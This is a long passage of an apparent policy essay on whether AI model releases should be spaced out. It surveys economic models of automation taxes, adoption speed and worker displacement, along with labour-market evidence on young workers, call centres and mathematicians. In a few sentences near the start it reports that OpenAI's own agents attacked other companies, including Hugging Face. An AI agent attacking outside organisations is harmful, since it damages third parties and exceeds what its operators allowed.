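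### Software engineers and economic inertia

Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI writes code well and few regulations restrict its use. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier many people expected output to rise enormously and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. AI can now do that at many companies. These companies still need engineers, and they release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off.

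Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the second part, but they argue that better models alone will not be enough to automate the other two. They conclude that there is no level of capability at which mass layoffs will suddenly begin, even in fields with few regulations.

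The experience of software firms counts against the most dramatic predictions, but it covers only a short period. Companies may still be learning how to reorganise around AI, as factory owners once did with electricity. That would be consistent with a slow transition, but it would also mean that much of the effect on jobs is still to come.

Others also report slow adoption. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, Vinsel (2026) says people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the change could take a century.

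Altman has come to a similar conclusion about the economy. In a podcast with David Senra in August 2026, he said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, according to The Next Web, because people keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies. He said he still does his own email, although OpenAI's tools could do it better. Altman was grateful for the inertia, which he thought would make the transition "smoother and slower". The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him calling some scepticism of rapid change "probably a good feature of human society".

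Altman has reason to want AI to look less threatening but also to want it to spread quickly, so his admission carries some weight. He has still expressed concern about speed. Fortune (2025) reported that he worried about how quickly ChatGPT had reshaped the world, and after OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, he spoke of giving society time to "harden". His admission and his concern are compatible if shops and offices change more slowly than attackers do.

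### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor still think governments need to act. Because nobody can predict most of the social effects of AI, they want institutions to be resilient enough to recover from unforeseen harms. In his slides, Narayanan recommends protecting the free press and fair labour markets, training workers, and teaching people how AI works. He also wants governments to promote the diffusion of AI, because people need experience with a technology to manage it well.

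Some of this regulation can come after a problem appears. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded with new limits, including circuit breakers that stop trading automatically. The crash was obvious and prices soon recovered, so it was relatively easy to learn from.

Narayanan opposes nonproliferation (keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few organisations) partly because he thinks it makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". If only a few companies have a capability for years, everyone else may be unprepared when a thief or a rival makes it widely available. This is a good argument against long, secretive restrictions, but a weaker one against briefly giving defenders access first.

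Resilience also takes time to build, and slow diffusion does not guarantee that anyone will build it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that US air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks have become obvious. They use this example to show how slowly institutions adopt new technology, but it also shows that an institution can have decades to adapt and still fail to.

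### Harm can arrive before average adoption

Supporters of spacing can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the average firm and still want more time for security, since a single criminal does not have to wait for other people to adopt AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, gives two reasons, both unrelated to how many businesses use AI, for new safeguards that guide the pace of the company's work: the attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity.

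Slow diffusion can make this problem worse. The inertia that protects an accountant's job also keeps a hospital from using AI to find weaknesses in its software. Three quarters of US businesses do not use AI, and few of them are likely to adopt AI security tools early. They still benefit when their software vendors fix flaws, but only if someone installs the fixes. The relevant comparison for cybersecurity is therefore between the quickest attackers and the slowest important defenders.

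Employers can also stop recruiting trainees before reorganising anything, because they expect AI to do that work in a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, but regard these occupations as exceptions. A slow rise in the national average gives people in such trades no extra time to adapt.

OpenAI's 2025 recommendations distinguish two possible futures. If AI develops like earlier technologies, society will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy should work. If superintelligence spreads at unprecedented speed, adaptation "in the normal way" may fail and typical regulation may not achieve much. The company thinks AI at late-2025 levels belongs to the first case and should spread widely with few new rules.

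Different capabilities of the same model can affect society at different speeds. A model might change what a criminal can do within twenty days but take twenty years to change how courts work. A single release interval would then be too short for the courts and perhaps unnecessarily long for routine improvements in office software. Delaying only particular dangerous capabilities would fit this pattern better.

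Narayanan also makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He thinks people can stay in control of AI as long as they oversee enough points in the process, and that a closed loop could end that control. In the September note he calls recursive self-improvement a better target for regulation than thresholds for computing power or harm. That could support limits on how developers use AI in their own research, but not longer intervals between public releases.

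## Economic models of how fast a disruptive technology should arrive

Although slow diffusion spares many workers a sudden shock, firms may still adopt a new technology faster than is best for everyone. This can happen even when the technology makes a country richer, if the people it displaces take years to find new work and the firms ignore the losses during those years. Economists have built several models of this problem, mostly about robots, office software or imports rather than frontier AI models. They recommend temporary taxes, insurance or slower adoption rather than longer intervals between releases.

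### Why firms can automate too fast

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, describe an economy with two kinds of occupation, only one of which firms can automate. Automation lowers wages in that occupation, so its workers want to leave, but they have to wait for chances to move, which come at random. Some people who move spend time unemployed or retraining, and all of them lose some productivity because some of their skills don't carry over to the new job. Their income falls and later partly recovers.

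Someone who expects a better income in a few years would normally borrow to get by until then. In the model, displaced workers can't borrow enough and have no insurance against the automation of their occupation, so they have to cut their spending when their income is lowest.

Firms ignore displaced workers' limited ability to borrow when they decide whether to automate. A firm automates if the later gains, discounted at the market interest rate, exceed the early costs, and that rate reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow freely. Suppose that more automation costs a displaced worker $1,000 this year and, because the economy grows, returns $1,500 in ten years. At an interest rate of 2%, the $1,500 is worth about $1,230 today, so the trade looks good. But a worker who can't pay this year's rent and can't borrow against the $1,500 would refuse it.

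The argument requires that workers are slow to change occupation and cannot borrow freely. If they could change occupation immediately, any remaining loss of income would be permanent, and they would have no reason to borrow. If they could borrow freely, they could spread the loss over many years, and the market interest rate would reflect their needs too. When changing occupation is slow and borrowing is hard enough, firms automate too much, even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality. In theory, a tax on automation, combined with taxes or subsidies on changing occupation, could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

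Beraja and Zorzi estimated the best policy by fitting a more detailed version of the model to the US economy from 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. Without a tax, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years. Under the best policy, this takes 22 years. The policy taxes investment in automation at about 5% at first and nearly 7% after a decade, then lowers the rate to roughly zero by year 25.

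Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by a modest 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi had put the gain at 4% in their 2022 draft, so such figures are sensitive to modelling choices.

AI could make this case for slowing down stronger or weaker. Beraja and Zorzi point out that AI for language tends to affect skilled workers with higher incomes, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or drivers. That weakens the case. But they also find larger gains from slowing automation when the wages of the two groups diverge faster than they did historically, which could well happen with AI.

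### Taxes that fade as workers move

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, ask a similar question but give the government a different motive. In their model, the government cares about displaced workers because an extra dollar is worth more to someone whose income has just fallen. The economy is a set of islands, each representing a type of job or a part of an industry. A new technology reaches some of the islands and becomes cheaper every year, and workers leave those islands at a constant rate.

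Their formula sets the tax on the technology, at each point in time, equal to the sum over all islands of:

(total wages on the island ÷ spending on the technology) × (social value of an extra dollar there ÷ average social value − 1) × (percentage fall in the island's wage when use of the technology rises by 1%)

The tax is therefore high when the technology sharply lowers wages, the affected workers are much poorer than others, and many of them are still on the island. It falls to zero in the long run because everyone eventually leaves.

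They applied the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s. To match the lasting wage losses in the data, they had to assume that only 2.7% of affected workers move to unaffected jobs each year. New generations replace another 2% a year, so it takes about 15 years for half of the affected group to leave. For workers exposed to competition from Chinese imports, the moving rate was 1.8%.

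The optimal tax on automation starts at 7% to 16%, depending on whether workers can borrow and share risks with one another. Without the tax, automation raised the welfare of unaffected workers by 8% and lowered that of affected workers by 1% to 3%. The tax would raise affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and reduce the other workers' welfare by 1 to 2 points.

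In one version of the model, where workers can save, the best policy is close to a delay. It shields workers from automation completely for about five years, which has the same effect as announcing the technology in advance and deploying it gradually from the sixth year. The delay helps because workers know automation is coming and save for it. Many might find saving difficult, since the median US household had only $1,714 in liquid wealth in 2010.

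Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, also favour a temporary tax, but tie its length to retirement. In their model, existing routine workers can no longer retrain, while young people choose their skills before they start work. A robot tax helps older routine workers by narrowing the pay gap between them and other workers. It also gives young people less reason to learn skills that robots complement, so the government should drop the tax once the older routine workers have retired. Their VoxEU summary gives rates of 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that.

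This schedule assumes that young people can tell which occupations will be safe. If developers keep training away each model's weaknesses, as Amodei expects, someone who picks an occupation that seems safe at 20 may find it automated by 25. Each new group of workers might then need protection, and the reason for ending the tax after three decades would no longer hold.

### Slower use and slower invention

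A tax on automation and slower technological progress both protect wages, but only the tax raises money that the government can give to displaced workers. Suppose that a machine does for $80 what a worker does for $100. With a 1% tax, the firm still buys the machine and pays the government 80 cents. If slower progress instead makes the machine 1% more expensive to build, the firm pays the same $80.80, but the extra 80 cents is used up in building the machine.

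Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a temporary tax on automation is worthwhile, but that slowing progress may not be. In their model, faster progress always raises welfare when the best tax is in place, because the government can use the tax to reproduce the effects of a slower technology on workers. They also calculate that, even without a tax, welfare would have been 0.42% lower if the technology that replaced routine jobs had advanced half as fast to the same final level.

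This complicates the case for spacing out AI releases, because a release hold resembles slower progress more than a tax. It keeps a model from all ordinary users, including those whose use would displace no workers, and it raises no money for people who lose their jobs. A training delay has the same drawbacks.

The 0.42% figure may not apply to AI. Lehr and Restrepo calculated it for a technology that spread over about two decades, and they did not run the calculation for AI. In the model, faster progress is more likely to be good when workers move quickly, when the income gap between affected and unaffected workers is small, and when most of the improvement comes late. It could be better for a technology to arrive more slowly if it improves very quickly from the start and affects workers who move slowly.

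### Waiting to learn about damage

In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), adopting a new technology slowly is beneficial because nobody yet knows how harmful it will be. The model leaves out workers' difficulties in changing jobs.

In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after finding that they harm learning. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will occur.

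A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance that a disaster strikes at that moment, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back and by the present value of all the later damage and lost output. Sectors with less potential for damage should therefore switch earlier.

In their example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors could not switch back. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

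In the model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because damage is assumed to grow along with the technology's abilities. The model uses a discount rate of 4% a year, so a permanent stream of damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its current yearly amount, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times that amount. The 60-year figure depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate, and the model does not cover growth above 4%. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology produces in output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

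Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with a very harmful use coming first because it is profitable. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman would prefer to tax each sector by the expected damage that its firms ignore. If that is too complicated, they suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors use the technology freely and high-risk ones wait until it has proved reasonably safe.

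Taxing all sectors at the same rate delays adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Longer gaps between general releases probably have the same effect, since each model reaches translators and power companies on the same day.

The argument also depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about harm as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. They call this a simplification and acknowledge that early use could teach people more. Gans (2024) examined the same question in a paper on the best rate of AI adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes from that work that a pause makes sense if people can learn about the harms during it, and otherwise only if they are very worried.

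In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can learn both by scaling up and by waiting. Scaling up reveals how dangerous the technology is, but the firm can't undo it. Waiting also provides information, but it postpones the benefits. The firm may care too little about harm to others, or gain more than society does if things go well, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

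They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period. The regulator raises or lowers the cap as new information arrives. A firm that chooses to go slower than the cap does no harm, because going slower keeps open the option of stopping. Among the policies that protect equally well against the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later, whatever the firm had done by then.

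Koh and Sanguanmoo mostly analyse learning, but they also consider using time to reduce the harm itself, for example by writing legal rules or developing vaccines. They model this as a chance in each period that a dangerous technology becomes safe. That chance shrinks or stays the same as the technology scales up, and the speed limit remains the best policy. This part of the theory is the closest to the adaptation argument, but they do not estimate how fast laws or defences improve, so they give no figure for the speed limit.

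A fixed waiting time between releases would not be a speed limit in their sense, because a developer could comply and make each step larger.

### Recent models of AI and jobs

Several models from 2025 and 2026 deal with AI directly and find other reasons why firms might automate too much. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces workers saves on wages but also reduces consumer spending. Most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms, so each firm automates too much. Basic income and retraining do not remove the excess, but a tax on each automated task does. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the problem over time.

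*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) applies a similar concern to the whole economy. It predicts a contraction if AI capability grows fast enough, institutions adapt slowly enough and the government redistributes too little. The contraction's depth and length depend on how quickly policy responds. The paper lists staged deployment among the ways to slow diffusion. Supporters of spacing fear the conditions that produce this contraction, but the paper is a stress test that assumes them, so it is not evidence that they hold.

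Automation can also cause harm that appears only a generation later. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which novices can learn a trade only by working with an expert. When experts use machines instead of novices, output rises at once, but the best methods spread more slowly and growth is lower from then on. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to the future. A longer interval between releases would postpone this harm, but would not prevent it unless firms used the time to find another way to train people.

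Asriyan (2026) also studies the automation of junior work and reaches a less interventionist conclusion. Automation lowers pay early in a career and raises it later, which makes careers that depend on experience less attractive. Fewer people enter them, so the supply of experienced workers falls. Workers can end up worse off in the long run, but the transition is still efficient in the economist's sense that any policy preventing the harm would hurt someone else. For example, workers who are already experienced would lose from such a policy, because they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay. A slowdown would therefore favor some groups of workers over others, and the fact that some workers suffer isn't enough to justify it.

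### An illustration of how releases add up

These models solve for a tax rate, the number of sectors that should have adopted a technology, or a cap on its scale. None of them includes a series of separate AI releases or derives an interval between them. A simple calculation with invented numbers can at least show what an interval would have to do to help workers.

Suppose that displaced workers find new places at a rate of λ = 0.2 a year. Half of them have then moved after about 3.5 years, and the average wait is 1/λ, or five years. Suppose also that each release displaces 1% of all workers. The backlog is the share of workers who are displaced and have not yet found a new place. Once releases have continued for long enough, its average is:

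average backlog = share of workers displaced per year ÷ λ

| Release pattern | Displaced by each release | Displaced per year | Average backlog | Backlog just after a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 1% | 2% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Every year | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Every year, with steps twice as large | 2% | 2% | 10% | 11.0% |

Moving from six-monthly to yearly releases halves the backlog if each release is as disruptive as before. But if developers keep improving their models at the old rate and each yearly release displaces 2% of workers, the average backlog is still 10%, and it rises slightly higher just after each release. Spacing reduces the average backlog only if it lowers the average rate of change. Pacing could therefore help workers where release holds alone would not.

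The moving rate matters as much as the interval. If an effective job-matching programme doubled λ to 0.4, the backlog would fall from 10% to 5% with no change to the release schedule. But 0.2 is already a generous assumption. Lehr and Restrepo's rate for routine jobs, including the arrival of new generations, is about 0.047, which would make every backlog in the table roughly four times as large. They also found that workers in Colombia would have had to move at 20% a year to justify how quickly the country cut tariffs in 1990, and they estimated the actual rate at 3%.

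Real releases would not displace equal numbers of people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms combine people and machines, shows that steady progress in AI can replace workers gradually for a while and then suddenly. Where some firms employ only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the first group. A schedule based on the effects of the last few releases could therefore be badly wrong about the effects of the next one.

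The calculation also assumes that people find work at the same rate no matter how many others are looking. If retraining courses fill up or employers have too few vacancies, people displaced all at once would wait longer for work than people displaced in several small groups. Smaller and more frequent releases would then be better for workers, which is OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment.

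### Paying displaced workers instead

One objection to delay is that, if the harm comes from lost income, the government could replace the income and let the technology arrive. Models of automation largely support this objection. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, payments aimed precisely at displaced workers would remove the case for taxing automation. Beraja and Zorzi agree that generous enough transfers could solve the problem they describe. Guerreiro and colleagues find that technical progress is always an improvement if the government can tax each type of worker differently, because it can then share the gains.

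*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows how a tax on workers whom AI makes more productive could keep the wages of workers it replaces at their old level. Because total output has grown, the taxed workers still gain. The necessary tax rate rises at first as AI becomes more productive, then falls once the gains are large. Compensation is therefore hardest to afford partway through the transition, when AI has already cut some wages but has not yet made the economy much richer.

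The usual reply is that governments are bad at finding the right people and paying them on time. The US programme for workers displaced by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, offers retraining, longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance. Officials first have to establish that trade caused each job loss, which is costly and subjective. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of income workers lost to trade, payments from the programme rose by less than one cent. In a review of past help for displaced workers, the US research organisation Equitable Growth (2026) notes that some efforts did not live up to their promises.

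Cost is another obstacle to compensating workers whose jobs are automated. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to give the average affected worker about $19,000, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total, to match the benefit of their automation tax. In their model, Trade Adjustment Assistance would be worth only about $28 billion even if Congress funded it at its 2022 level indefinitely. Broader benefits reach more people, but much of the money goes to people technology has not affected.

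If Beraja and Zorzi are right about why displacement hurts, workers need support in the first years after losing a job, before they have found new work and while they can't borrow. A payment that begins five years after the job loss would miss most of that period.

However, a tax on automation can also arrive late, because legislators have to pass it and officials have to decide what counts as automation. Beraja and Zorzi think that decision could be especially hard for AI software, and *The AI Layoff Trap* acknowledges that the government would need to observe how much each firm automates. The main advantage of a release hold over the policies in these economic models is that it is quicker, since a developer can impose one without a new law. That advantage has to be weighed against the loss to everyone who would have used the AI model harmlessly.

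A hold of a few months would help displaced workers most if the government already had a payment scheme nearly ready. A government could also pass the scheme in advance, with payments that start automatically when job losses reach a set level. It would then have little need for the hold.

Income support is much less useful against the damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because money that covers a clerk's rent can't retrieve medical records that criminals have published or restore trust in an election. For harms like these, the case for going slowly depends on whether people can learn about the danger, or build defences against it, before the technology spreads.

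## How long workers take to adjust

Workers can adjust to a new technology in several ways, some much faster than others. An accountant whose firm brings in AI may keep the same job but do different tasks. Someone who loses a job can look for similar work with another employer, retrain, or move into another occupation. Young people who have not started work can choose a different career. The number of people still adjusting when the next model arrives depends on which options they have and how long each takes.

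### After a layoff

People who lose a job may find another fairly soon and still be worse off for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the early 1980s after years with the same employer. Using workers' earnings histories and information about their firms, they estimated that, in the long term, these workers earned an average of 25% less a year than they would have otherwise.

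The losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the worker's former industry and the local labour market. They also began before the worker left the firm, so income support that starts on the day of a layoff would not cover those early losses.

In a newer study, *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) used linked records of workers and employers in Washington State to follow people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Their earnings fell mainly because their hourly wages dropped when they lost their jobs and then recovered slowly. Losing an employer that paid unusually well explained only 17% of the earnings loss. Getting people back into work quickly would therefore leave much of the loss in place, and the unemployment rate can return to normal while their earnings are still low.

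Both studies concern layoffs in hard times, so they may overstate the harm AI would do to existing staff. A profitable firm that adopts AI can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. Nobody in the department then suffers a 25% loss, but it has fewer openings.

### When a region loses its industry

According to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*, Chinese exports of manufactured goods rose from 1992 and shot up after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many American factories could not compete. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) found in *The China shock* that wages and labour-force participation stayed low and unemployment stayed high in the affected areas for at least a decade after the shock began. Workers in the affected industries changed jobs more often and earned less over their lifetimes.

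The same economists later checked whether these areas had recovered. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), they compared US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, from 2000 to 2019. The surge in imports levelled off in 2010, so they could observe the nine years after the shock stopped growing. In 2019, the areas that had faced more import competition still had less manufacturing employment, less employment overall and lower income per person. Import competition had reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, just over half of the total change in that share.

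Economists had expected other local employers to hire the former factory workers, or the workers to move away. In their slides, Autor and colleagues report that neither non-manufacturing employment nor population adjusted much. Bertrand (2021), in a published comment on the study, notes that the expected moves to places with better jobs "broadly failed to occur".

The years after 2010 were a pause of sorts, but nine years were not enough for workers to catch up, so a pause in AI progress might not be enough either.

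AI may be easier to adjust to than Chinese imports in one respect, because much of the office work it can do is in large cities with many other employers, whereas factories often dominated a town. But Chinese imports did not affect most service jobs, so former factory workers could look for other kinds of work. That may be less true for people displaced by a general-purpose model.

### Waiting for a new generation

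Sometimes an economy adjusts mainly because young people make different choices from their parents. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compare the arrival of electricity and assembly lines in US factories after 1900 with the arrival of computers and modern communications after 1980. Using US census records of men aged 16 to 64, they measured how quickly workers moved into the occupations that stood to gain most from each technology.

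After 1900, workers moved quickly into occupations tied to manufacturing, such as machinist, and by 1920 employment in these occupations had risen relative to others. The shift was only 21% larger among men under 30 than among older men.

After 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose within a decade, so employers evidently wanted more workers. But relative employment in these occupations did not grow until after 2000, and over 40 years it grew only half as much as manufacturing-intensive employment had after 1900. Younger people accounted for almost all of the growth, and men aged 30 and over hardly moved into these occupations.

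Adão and colleagues think the main reason is that the new computer-intensive jobs were less like the jobs people already had. They measure the distance between an old occupation and a new one as the sum, over manual, routine and cognitive tasks, of:

share of the task in the old occupation × log (share in the old occupation ÷ share in the new one)

The distance between two occupations is zero if they have the same mix of tasks. Suppose a clerk's work is 10% manual, 70% routine and 20% cognitive. A machinist's job that is 30% manual, 60% routine and 10% cognitive is at a distance of about 0.14. A manager's job that is 10% manual, 20% routine and 70% cognitive is at 0.63, so the clerk would probably find it harder to become a manager. In the real data, the occupations that gained from computers were further from the rest of the economy than those that gained from the factory innovations.

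No detailed data on tasks exist for 1900, so Adão and colleagues had to assume that occupations ranked by task much as they did in 1980. They also consider two other explanations. It seems unlikely that changing occupation was easier in 1900, because many people had to move from farms to cities with little insurance. The other explanation, that computers suited the young, fits poorly with German data, in which older and younger workers in similarly affected occupations used computers and the internet about equally.

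Retraining could let older workers avoid this long wait. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, an earlier version of the same research, found that recent innovations in cognitive work led to much more training among younger generations but only a weak response among older ones. Older workers may train less because they have fewer years left to recover the cost of a course, and many can't go without pay while they take it, rather than because they can't learn. Training places may also run out. In the model in *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), faster adoption of AI overwhelms retraining programmes, and some workers give up and leave the labour force permanently.

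### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Some of the most detailed evidence on AI concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows a fixed set of US firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees at any time, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and track employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

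Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations has fallen by about 11% since 2022, while in the other three it has grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

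The shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did not leave their jobs at a higher rate than others. Many of the people affected may therefore never have held the jobs that AI took over. Such people don't appear in studies of layoffs, and compensation for losing a job would not reach them.

The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work. This pattern is the best reason to think AI is at least partly responsible, because a general slowdown in hiring would not obviously produce it.

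Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which has few very small firms, than in national surveys. Adjusting for education changes the result most. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. The difference shrinks to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. With further adjustments it is about 8 points and no longer clearly different from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's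 effect.

### Changes in tasks but not in pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the strongest contrary study, uses Danish data on which workers and firms actually used AI. It links survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including software development, customer support, journalism and teaching. The study compares chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

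Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not measurably changed users' earnings or hours, even for people who used them every day. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%, and there was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations studied.

Tasks had changed more. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with an active AI policy had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% where the employer had done nothing. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Among all users, 85% put the time they saved into other tasks. So some people adapted within two years without changing jobs, and encouragement from employers seems to have helped.

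By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more than non-users had, by an amount equal to about 4% of a full-time job per user. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Many went into IT support or office work, where employers don't require formal credentials. This could mean that AI makes it easier to enter an unfamiliar occupation, which would reduce an obstacle that slowed the transition to computers. But most of these workers moved up by choice, and people who have just lost a job may not do as well.

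Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States. Firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on young workers any more than other firms, which suggests that something other than AI caused the decline.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparing firms in this way could miss some effects of AI. A firm might cut recruitment before it adopts AI, and a firm that doesn't use AI might cut jobs after losing customers to a rival that does. The Danish data also end in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that can do a day's work on their own, or about the period in which the US gap widened from 15% to 19%.

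Studies of the whole US workforce have found little disruption. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites two assessments from June 2026. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

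These results are compatible with a real problem for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their hiring would barely change the total.

### Call centres

Call centres are an early test of how workers fare when AI can do much of their job. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

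A fall of 5.3% in under three years is slow enough that many firms could manage it by replacing fewer of the people who leave. The prospects of those who leave are more worrying. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of workers who change jobs move into technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

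The Philippines seems to contradict this trend. Its industry association says contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. One possible reason is that AI makes it easier to move work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". Philippine growth is compatible with a global decline if companies are closing call centres in rich countries faster than they are opening them in the Philippines.

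J.C. Punongbayan, an economist, writes in The Straits Times that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, though Punongbayan thinks the old target was unrealistic. It would have required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025. He says growth gives the country time to prepare, and he wants publicly funded training tied to jobs that employers need to fill. He would judge the training by whether people get those jobs, keep them and earn more.

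### A profession that changed its mind in months

Workers' career expectations can change much faster than their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. During those months, AI had produced a series of important results, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

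The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measures expectations, and many who expect to leave may stay. One respondent thought it more likely that AI would eventually force them out, but planned to "ignore this and proceed with math for now". Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions, so the mood may have worsened since.

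Adapting can be hard even for mathematicians, who are highly educated and good at learning difficult things. A doctorate often takes about five years, and a student who started in 2022 chose the field before ChatGPT existed. Several respondents did not know what to prepare for. One said that the greatest source of stress was not knowing how universities would judge candidates in future. Another wondered what they could contribute in five to ten years even if they got a permanent post next year.

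Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that mathematicians would have to change how they work even if AI progress stopped today. They want universities to rely less on published papers when hiring and more on talks, discussion and mentoring. Delaying the next model would not bring back the old profession. It could, however, give departments time to agree on such criteria before the criteria went out of date, so that young mathematicians would at least know what to aim for.

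### Adjustment times and release intervals

The evidence gives very different times for different ways of adjusting:

| Way of adjusting | Time observed | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same job | Under way within two years of ChatGPT's release in Denmark | The data stop before AI agents became common |
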